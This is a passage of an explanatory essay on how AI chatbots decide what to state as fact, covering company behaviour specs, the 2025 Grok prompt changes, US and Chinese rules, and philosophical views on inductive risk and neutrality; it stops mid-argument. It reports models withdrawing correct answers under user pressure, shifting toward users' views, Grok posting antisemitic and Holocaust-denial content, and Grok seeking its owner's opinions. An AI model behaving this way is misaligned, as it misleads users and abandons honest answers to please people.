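| Say whether one policy would help or harm | 72–89% | Would extending rent control reduce the supply of housing? |
| Judge whether evidence supports a claim | 71–77% (best models) | Does the San Francisco study show that renters lose overall? |
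| Compare two policies together with their separate effects | 33.8% (average) | What if the city also restricted condominium conversions? |

The last figure is close to what random guessing would score with three options. On the policy questions, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with a climate simulation, which is only an estimate. The percentages probably don't apply to economics, but the general pattern might, because a widely published fact is easier to reproduce than a judgement about how two policies interact. The tenants' organiser eventually proposed a combination of two policies to her council, so she should give an AI's judgement of it much less weight than its summary of the economists' votes.

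Someone who rejects every unwelcome answer to a textbook question will therefore usually be wrong. The Exodus believer has little reason to doubt an AI that tells him what most archaeologists think, and more reason to question what it concludes from the missing evidence. Doubt is also more reasonable when the fact may have changed recently, the claim is only days old, or the answer depends on a calculation the AI doesn't show. In these cases the user can open the sources, though few people seem to. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted what they got, but only 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to the original sources.

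Many users will argue with the AI instead, but this is a poor test of an answer if the AI also gives way when it is right. Suppose the tax-cut supporter objects to 100 unwelcome answers, of which 90 are right. If the AI withdraws 35% of its right answers, roughly the rate in the climate experiment, and 60% of its wrong ones, which is a guess, it will withdraw about 32 right answers and 6 wrong ones. He will feel each time that he has caught a mistake, but about five times in six he will have replaced a correct answer with a false one.

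An objection that gives a reason may work better, provided the supporter checks whether the AI's reply addresses that reason. He can also ask for the evidence without revealing which answer he wants. In Timoneda's conversations, pressing for a direct answer moved the systems slightly towards the scientific consensus on climate change, and it moved Grok the most, by 0.85 points each time. If the supporter asks which revenue estimate the answer relies on and then reads it, he can judge the estimate itself, which won't change when he objects to it.

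## Who decides today what an AI states as fact?

When the tax-cut supporter asks ChatGPT, Claude or Grok whether tax cuts pay for themselves, the answer depends on what economists have found and on choices the system's owner has already made. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how ChatGPT and Claude should behave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published some of the instructions it gives Grok. Governments have added their own demands.

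### How an owner's choice reaches an answer

A company first chooses what text its model learns from. Removing one kind of text from the training data, or adding more of another, changes what the model can state from memory. The change takes effect only after the company trains the model again, which is slow and expensive. Outsiders can rarely trace an answer to a particular document.

Next, people rank the model's answers. They follow guidelines that the company writes, so one sentence about what counts as bias can affect thousands of rankings. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's training material told such workers to look out for "woke ideology". AI models now do some of the ranking too. Anthropic, for example, has Claude rank possible answers using the document that sets out Claude's principles.

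A company can also instruct the finished model through a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the user's first message and that most users never see. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI's abilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

If the AI searches the web, the company can influence which pages it finds and which it treats as reliable, as He, Horne and Nevo did with their two fact-checking bots.

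Some of these methods are much easier to detect than others. A company that wanted its AI to describe tax cuts more favorably could add a sentence to the system prompt, and anyone could read it if the company published its prompts. If the company changed the raters' guidelines instead, the answers would shift after the next round of training, but the published prompt would stay the same.

### When the evidence is clear and the user objects

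OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules and examples here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 2025 update mainly added rules for teenagers, and the 18 August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI wants answers to factual questions to draw on reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. The facts should stay the same however the user words the question. If the user has taken a side, the model can ask why, but it should not change its stance just to agree.

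OpenAI illustrates this with a user who believes that the Earth is flat. If he says the horizon looks flat, the model should explain why a very large sphere looks flat from the ground, and mention that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If he just insists that the Earth is flat, it should reply, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" The model keeps its answer in both cases, but argues for it only when the user seems willing to discuss the evidence.

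OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer as best, a confident wrong one as worst, and no answer as better than any wrong one. A model that followed this ranking would guess less than one trained on the usual scoring. OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think", and to give percentages, like the 99% that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI gave, only when a user asks for them.

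Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's constitution*, in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith were the main authors, with contributions from many other people and several Claude models. The constitution rules out even white lies, as well as true statements chosen to create a false impression. *Claude's Constitution*, a summary on the site hugobowne, lists freedom from "epistemic cowardice" among the traits Claude should have, which means it shouldn't give a vague answer just to avoid annoying someone. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even to people who won't like it.

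*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's view that Claude's influence on society makes honesty even more important for it than for a person. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own opinions could make a whole society's views more alike, so Anthropic also asks it to protect users' independence of mind by helping them weigh the evidence themselves. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on scripted examples, which makes its constitution a less exact guide to what Claude will tell a particular user.

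The instructions that xAI gave Grok in mid-2025 were mostly about which sources to doubt. According to Fortune, xAI instructed Grok in a May version not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and in the July version to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Neither instruction covers what Grok should do when a user rejects a well-supported answer. It is also unclear how Grok should treat economists under these instructions, because their votes are evidence of expert opinion but they could also count as mainstream authority.

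All these documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and the climate tests showed how readily models abandon correct answers under pressure.

### When the question turns on values

OpenAI generally wants the model to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the laws, norms and range of views without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly condemn. A user can also ask for one side of an argument. If someone writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, it should make the case for taxes.

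OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy shows how hard it is to separate facts from values. It lists revenue and fairness as arguments for, and lost investment, slower innovation and capital flight as arguments against, then concludes that tax policy involves a balance. Fairness is a question of values, but how much investment a tax increase would discourage is a factual one, and the answer doesn't indicate which of the economic effects it lists are supported by evidence. A few paragraphs earlier, OpenAI tells its models to give each position attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is.

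Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with very different politics. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on heated issues. Anthropic applies this restraint mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, as with the ethics of abortion. It warns against false balance on other questions.

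According to The Decoder, Grok 4's system prompt called for sources representing all parties on contentious topics and allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported.

Timoneda's conversations about abortion give some idea of how far models follow these rules. Claude often refused, which fits Anthropic's default. GPT-5.5 answered readily, but that didn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules, because the fictional users pressed for a direct answer and OpenAI lets a model pick a side under pressure. GPT-5.5 also shifted towards each user's view, which is harder to reconcile with the rule against changing a stance to please someone.

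### Who can change the defaults

Many people use ChatGPT's underlying models through other companies' apps, where different rules can apply. OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command, with its own fixed rules first, then its other instructions, then the app developer's, then the user's. The rule on objectivity is a default that developers and users can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should do so even though the user may not know about the instruction.

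If a landlords' association builds a housing assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to argue against rent control, the assistant could give the tenants' organiser a one-sided answer and still follow OpenAI's model rules. Under those rules, honesty is also a default that explicit instructions can override, though OpenAI warns that an app that misleads people may violate its separate usage policies. Anthropic is stricter about honesty. Businesses can give Claude a persona, limit its topics or ask for one-sided material such as debate practice, but they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them.

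OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it wants to prevent other companies' changes from introducing biases that would keep users from forming informed opinions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public framework for how OpenAI's models should behave. In it, OpenAI also commits never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. The company explains that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

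A company's interests can also affect its model's answers. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who study the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. OpenAI addresses part of this problem with an example in which its model writes a critique of OpenAI on request. Both companies still write the rules for their own models and decide whether the models have followed them.

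### The owner who rejected Grok's answers

In June 2025, a user of Musk's social network X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in American politics since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Most published counts of deaths at the time supported Grok's answer, although the totals depend on which attacks researchers classify as political. A few days later, Musk said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct its errors, and train a new model on the result. He also asked X users to send in statements that were politically incorrect but true.

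xAI changed the instructions first. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over the same holiday weekend, PolitiFact reports, xAI added the instruction about biased media viewpoints and told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the new wording. On 9 July Musk introduced Grok 4, which he said would be "maximally truth-seeking".

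The next day Grok named misinformation among the biggest threats to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. After another change to its instructions on 11 July, Grok named low birth rates instead. According to The Decoder, the new instructions told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust" mainstream media. Three days earlier, Grok had answered that there were potentially infinite genders, but it now called this "subjective fluff" and claimed that science recognised only two. On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

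The New York Times put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok to test how far these changes had shifted its answers. Between May and 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, and that the Times took this as a sign that system prompts gave Musk little control. A company can use a prompt to tell a model which sources to distrust, but how the model interprets that instruction still depends on its training.

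Grok 4 also searched for its owner's views without being instructed to. When a TechCrunch reporter asked about immigration policy, the model's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's views. It did not do this for a question about the best type of mango. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, then used information about who built it to look up its maker's views. The company later said it had fixed the problem. An owner can therefore influence a model's answers unintentionally if the model has learned to treat the owner's opinion as relevant.

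Outsiders could follow much of this because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May, after an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without permission and Grok repeated it in public. But xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on an instruction to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that this instruction was missing from the published prompt history.

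Musk reacted to Grok's answer on political violence much as the tax-cut supporter might react to an answer on revenue, by blaming the sources. He had some reason to suspect a left lean, because most tests of chatbots from that period found one. But he judged Grok by whether its answer agreed with him. Unlike the supporter, who can only stop trusting an AI that contradicts him, Musk could have the system changed for everyone. The new instructions also affected far more than the answers he disliked, because an instruction to distrust the media applies to every question on which the model consults media sources.

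### What governments require

The United States government has set rules for the large language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump signed them on 23 July 2025 as Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order targets models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example, according to *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

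The order has two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The second principle therefore might not cover a partisan lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text.

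Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. As director of the White House budget office, he required every new contract for a language model to include the principles, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

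- the rules on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, including the system prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is contradictory, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought discourages them from demanding the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo sets no minimum score for accuracy or neutrality, so a vendor mostly has to show what it did rather than how its model performs.

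The rules don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there. They also don't regulate what companies offer the public, but they may still affect it, because a company may prefer not to maintain a separate version for the government. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to put the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

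China regulates AI output for the public much more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They ban content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity. The same article requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but has no rule for cases where an accurate statement conflicts with the official values.

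Under technical requirements China issued in 2024, a company must sample each source of training text and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should decline, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse to discuss politics. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

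OpenAI uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings as an example of a subject its models should discuss. Its example of a good answer calls them a massacre and mentions that China censors the subject, while a reply that only describes the square as a famous landmark would break its rules. In January 2025, journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the killings, and it declined to answer. A user in Beijing who asks both systems may learn more from DeepSeek's refusal about the two companies' rules than about the killings.

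### Officials who objected to particular answers

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and some put Donald Trump last. Bailey called the answers misleading, suggested they might break the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal documents on how the companies shaped their chatbots' output. News reports said Microsoft's chatbot had apparently refused to rank anyone. Bailey's letters opened an inquiry but did not establish that any company had broken the law.

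A ranking of presidents on antisemitism depends on facts about what each of them did and on judgements about how much weight to give an embassy move, a speech or a dinner guest. Bailey treated such a ranking as a factual statement that could be false, like a claim about a product.

French prosecutors acted on a much clearer falsehood. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used to disinfect against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor added the post to an existing investigation of X. Grok later posted a correction. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 as part of the wider case.

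### The tax question under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to the tax-cut supporter. The row for xAI covers only the July 2025 instructions described above.

| Rules | "Do tax cuts pay for themselves?" | He insists that they do | "Should taxes be lower?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give the best-supported answer | Discuss any reasons he offers; otherwise keep the answer and stop | Present both sides without a stance |
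| Anthropic | Answer plainly where the evidence is clear | Keep the answer and help him judge the evidence | Give balanced information and volunteer no opinion |
| xAI | Use sources from all sides and treat media opinion as biased | No specific instruction | Politically incorrect claims allowed if well supported |
| US order | Answer truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty | No specific rule | No built-in partisan judgement unless he prompts it or can readily see it |
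| China | Answer accurately | No specific rule | Nothing that offends core socialist values |

A model that followed any row could tell him that most economists on the Clark Center's panel reject his belief. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ more once he objects. If he replies that federal revenue rose in the years after a tax cut, both would still have the model explain that inflation and ordinary growth raise revenue too, so revenue should be compared with what the government would have collected without the cut. If he replies only that economists are all left-wing, OpenAI's flat-Earth example suggests that the model should let the matter drop, while Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether more evidence would help him.

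If he works for a federal agency, he could also use the American rules to report the answer as partisan. Someone at the agency would then have to decide whether it was truthful. The White House's own economists published a paper presenting the 2025 tax law as a way to reduce the deficit, so an official who relies on that paper might find the answer biased, while one who relies on the Clark Center's votes would find it accurate. Vought's memo doesn't specify which official should prevail.

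## Whose values should an AI's truth-telling serve?

Even if both officials accepted the same revenue figures, they could disagree about when an AI should mention them. Suppose the tax-cut supporter asks an AI to correct the grammar of a letter to his senator, and the letter claims that tax cuts pay for themselves. The AI could correct only the grammar, or it could also mention that nearly all the economists on the Clark Center's panel reject the claim. Which response is better depends on whom the AI should serve and how, which no one can determine from budget records.

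### Choices that evidence can't make

Besides deciding whether to raise a fact unasked, an AI chooses which facts to include and how to word them. If half the patients with some illness die within 14 months, it is also true that half live longer, and a patient may find the second version much easier to hear. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) suggests that accuracy tests can miss problems with these choices. Across 300 answers from six models to patients' questions, a score for risky wording had almost no correlation with the rate of factual error (−0.065, on a scale from −1 to 1).

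A developer must also decide whether the AI may ever say something false, for example to comfort a dying person, and how much evidence it needs before stating a claim as fact.

Many scientists and philosophers want to keep values out of science. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that this ideal lets values influence which topics scientists study, but not how they assess evidence. A developer could apply the same rule to AI, so that values affect which facts an answer includes but not what the AI judges to be true. The rule is hard to apply when deciding how much evidence the AI needs before it states something plainly. This seems to be a question about evidence, but the answer also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

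### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements in their role as scientists, not just as citizens. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

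Heather Douglas developed the argument in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes her example of toxicologists testing whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in animals. If they use a lenient statistical threshold, they will raise more false alarms, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation. If they use a strict one, they will miss more real harm, and public health will suffer. Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh these consequences when they decide how much proof to require.

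The same problem arises when an AI answers two people. Suppose a student and a tenant both ask whether rent control covers a certain building, and the AI is 90% sure that it does. The student wants an example for an essay. The tenant plans to refuse a rent increase and could be evicted if the building isn't covered. If the AI says "yes", both will rely on the answer. If it says "probably, but check with the city", each will spend $50 worth of time checking and find out for certain. These figures are invented.

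| | Student | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if she relies on a wrong answer | $100 | $6,000 |
| Expected loss from a plain "yes" (10% chance of error) | $10 | $600 |
| Cost of checking | $50 | $50 |
| Confidence at which a plain "yes" becomes the better answer | 50% | 99.2% |

The student is better off with the plain answer and the tenant with the cautious one, although the evidence is the same. Using one threshold for everybody would still involve a value judgement. A threshold of 90% would spare the student some trouble but leave the tenant worse off, and one of 99.2% would send thousands of students to check things they could safely have assumed. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) presents a method for capping the share of false answers among those a system gives, but somebody still has to choose the cap.

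An AI could avoid much of this by telling both users "90%" and letting them decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this objection in 1956, arguing that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. Rudner had already considered the idea and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. That is true, but the objection still mostly holds. Once the tenant hears "90%", she can weigh the consequences of being wrong for herself. The AI must still judge how carefully to estimate the figure, but that usually matters less than the choice between "yes" and "probably". The practical difficulties are greater, because the AI's percentages would have to be well calibrated and few people want one attached to every sentence.

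Uygun Tunç and Tunç object more broadly that scientists' own standards are enough to set thresholds. They argue that social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people have no shared way to settle disputes about values. But they separate deciding whether the evidence supports a claim from deciding what to do, and the tenant's case fits that distinction. The AI estimates 90% for both women. The different consequences they face affect only how it words the answer, which is advice to somebody about to act.

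### A believer and a patient

Two cases help compare views about whose values should guide these choices. In one, the observant Jew asks an AI whether the Exodus happened. In the other, a woman with advanced cancer pastes a scan report into a chatbot and asks what "metastatic" means. From the report, the AI can work out that half of patients like her die within 14 months. She hasn't asked how long she has to live, and she may not want to know.

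### Accuracy alone

The simplest view is that an AI should serve nobody's values and just be accurate. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Outsiders can check whether a system meets this standard without finding out why it made a statement or what harm the statement did. A rule that an AI say only what it believes would be harder to check, and a company could get around it by training its system to believe convenient falsehoods.

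A stricter version would require an AI to give everyone the same answer. Evans and colleagues don't require this, and would let the acceptable risk of error vary with the context. But they worry that an AI that talks to each person separately could lie to people who know little about a subject and tell experts the truth, so the experts would never notice. Giving everyone the same answer would let experts catch the mistakes for everyone else.

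However, the accuracy standard leaves most other choices open. It almost never requires an AI to volunteer information, and a system can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Evans and colleagues reply with a method they call *truthfulness amplification*, in which users ask a truthful system whether a day of independent research would change their minds, or whether a fair third party would call its answer misleading. A system that had misled them would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or tell a plain falsehood that others could catch. This method helps only people who already suspect a problem, and readers of a skilfully slanted summary often have no such suspicion.

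Under this view, the AI should not flatly tell the believer that archaeology confirms the Exodus as scripture tells it. It probably also should not flatly say that nobody ever left Egypt, because that claims more than the evidence shows. It may explain "metastatic" to the patient and leave out the survival figures, but it should not tell her that she will recover. Evans and colleagues accept that some falsehoods do good, such as white lies or a counsellor's lie that stops someone from harming himself. They would still have the AI decline to comment in most such cases, with a few tightly controlled exceptions.

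As they point out when discussing privacy, a refusal protects a secret only if the system refuses consistently. If an AI mentions survival only when the outlook is good, patients will learn what the omission means. To spare the woman with cancer, the AI would also have to withhold good news from other patients until they ask.

### What the user wants to know

The patient might object that, however accurate the answer, she should decide what to hear about her own life. She may want to spend the coming months without a number in her head. Choosing not to know can be reasonable, as it may be for people at risk of Huntington's disease who decline the genetic test. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation as steering a model to the values of a particular user, and by her reasoning an AI should do this for her.

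This view seems to let the tax-cut supporter have the revenue estimate he prefers, which would be sycophancy by request. A defender can reply that people may choose which questions the AI answers, but not what the answers are. The patient may tell the AI not to discuss survival, but may not have it report a longer survival than the evidence supports. Likewise, the supporter may ask it only to correct his grammar, but may not have it assure him that tax cuts raise revenue. Even someone who asks for comforting lies has a reason to accept this limit, because without it she could not believe the AI when it gave her good news.

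Other people's interests also limit how far an AI should respect someone's wish not to know. A patient who doesn't want to know mostly affects herself and her family, but a legislator who doesn't want to know what a tax cut costs is voting on everyone's behalf.

An AI also has to find out what the user wants to know without giving the answer away. If it asks "Would you like to discuss your prognosis?" only after reading a bad scan, the user can infer the bad news from the question. It could instead ask everyone who shares medical records, before reading them. Guessing from a person's background would often fail. In a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, published in 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues found that 35% of Korean Americans thought a patient should be told a terminal prognosis, compared with 69% of European Americans. An AI that followed the majority view in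 each group would go against the views of about a third of its members.

The believer's case is easier because he asked a direct question and presumably wants an answer. If he had asked what the Passover liturgy teaches about the Exodus, the AI could have answered without mentioning archaeology.

### Evidence before verdicts

People may not want what helps them make up their own minds. Someone who cares most about users' autonomy would want an AI to show its evidence rather than give verdicts. The tenants' organiser could then weigh current tenants' gains against other renters' losses herself, instead of accepting the weighing behind the AI's verdict.

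But evidence isn't much help to people who can't assess it, and nobody can master archaeology, oncology and public finance. An AI that gives only evidence also influences the user by choosing what to show, and that influence is harder to see. An AI can instead give a verdict and show its reasons. It can tell the user what most specialists conclude, separate that from its own inferences, and point out what the user can check.

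The AI could begin by telling the believer what most scholars doubt, and then explain why. Excavators have found no trace in Sinai of a population that included 600,000 men. An Egyptian inscription from about 1208 BC, celebrating the pharaoh Merneptah's victories, already lists Israel among the peoples of Canaan. Some scholars think that a much smaller group did leave Egypt. Unlike a one-word answer, this explanation would let him see that the evidence counts heavily against the numbers in scripture but much less against the possibility that the story is based on some real event.

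Autonomy gives the patient two conflicting claims. She needs to know roughly how long she might live to plan her remaining time, but she is also entitled to decide not to know. Offering to discuss her prognosis respects both claims better than staying silent or giving her a table of survival rates unasked. Even if she accepts, the figures may need explaining, because a patient could mistake a median survival time for a deadline. When the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in 1982 that his cancer had a median survival of eight months, he knew that half of patients live longer than the median, some of them much longer, and he had reasons to expect to be one of them. He lived for another 20 years.

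### Different systems for different communities

So far each view has concerned one AI talking to one user. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, focus instead on how AI can serve people who disagree. Training on human ratings usually fits a model to average preferences, which treats disagreement as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly warns that such training may build in a single set of consensus values. A religious community might prefer its own system, much as some prefer their own schools.

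Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism:

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

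Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating opinion surveys, but it makes little sense for answering one person's factual question. If 30% of a population thought that tax cuts pay for themselves, a model built this way would tell three users in ten that they do.

Overton pluralism has a less obvious problem with facts. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular mistake could therefore count as reasonable if nobody had conclusively refuted it. They recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. This would help if "support" meant evidence and not just popularity.

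A community's own AI is closest to the steerable kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one existing design, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with smaller models for particular communities. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model told to adopt a perspective may change its answers and still misrepresent that perspective. For example, adding a few Hebrew words to a secular summary of the Exodus would not make it a Jewish answer. Jews also disagree among themselves about the Exodus, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce such differences to a stereotype.

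Separate systems could also leave communities with fewer facts in common, and let their leaders keep facts from members who have doubts. A teenager whose only AI belongs to her religious school may never learn that most archaeologists question the Exodus story. The best answer is to let a community's system speak for its tradition, but require it to make clear when it is doing so. It could accurately say that the Torah teaches that 600,000 men left Egypt, but the claim that archaeologists have confirmed this would be false whichever community owned the system. Members would also need to be free to ask another AI.

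The patient's community might prefer doctors to speak to the family first, and a hospital run by that community could build its AI to do the same. But she may not share this preference, so the AI would still need to ask her.

### Neutrality between sides

A developer who wants one system for everybody might try to make it neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) think that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and acknowledges that reasonable people disagree. But they argue that nobody can fully achieve it, because moderate views are also political positions and refusing to take a side tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It is also hard to tell whether a developer has succeeded, since nobody can be sure of the developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer.

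They therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with drawbacks. For example, an AI can refuse political questions, but this might keep members of a minority from learning their rights. It can reply with a related fact instead of an answer, but if someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the AI replies that schools now get 30%, it may seem to endorse that figure. It can present every reasonable view, at the risk of making weak ones look as credible as strong ones. It can also label its own bias, which leaves the bias in place.

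Two of the proposals conflict directly. Under what Fisher and colleagues call *uniform neutrality*, a system gives the same answer whatever information it has about the user. Under *reflective neutrality*, each user gets a system that matches their leaning. The tenants' organiser and her landlord would get the same answer under the first and different answers under the second. A developer told to "be neutral" therefore still doesn't know whether the AI should adapt to its users.

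Neutrality is also difficult because the evidence often favours one side. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so an AI that treats them equally may have to use worse information. A defender of neutrality can reply that an AI should be neutral about values but not about evidence. When answering the believer, it would take no position on whether God brought Israel out of Egypt, but would report what excavators have found. Neutrality is less useful for the patient, who isn't in a dispute with anyone. At most, it would mean telling her, if she asks, both that half of patients die within 14 months and that half live longer.

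### An answer both sides approve of

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) offers a definition of neutrality that researchers can test, based on how people on each side of an issue rate an answer. An answer qualifies only if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among the answers that qualify, the neutral one is the one both sides approve of most equally.

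The researchers chose 20 American issues that divide people over values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and found ten questions about each on Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Each question got eight answers. Five were the ordinary responses of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

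The 7,434 participants, all Americans recruited online, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores below are average ratings, not percentages of people, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree). The last column gives the number of issues on which that answer was the most neutral of the eight.

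| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
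| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The balanced answers did best, and each side rated them only about 8% lower than answers that argued its own case. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Equal approval isn't enough by itself, though. Both sides rated Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer got a higher rating from one side without getting a lower one from the other.

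On the most divisive subjects, some people preferred an answer that took their side to a balanced one. Conservatives rated the balanced answer on abortion 26% lower than the one on their side, and liberals rated the balanced answer on cutting police funding 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers that there were not two sides to the question.

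Each test picked the best of eight answers, so a better one may exist. Only GPT wrote balanced answers, and other models might have written better or worse ones. People also read a single answer in a survey, and that may not show which system they would use every day.

### When one side has the facts wrong

Stray and colleagues tested questions about values, not disputed facts, and they acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They still expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because people will mark down an answer that misleads in the other side's favour, but they leave this for future research to test.

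There is a reason to doubt it. Suppose an AI could give three answers about whether tax cuts pay for themselves, with these invented ratings:

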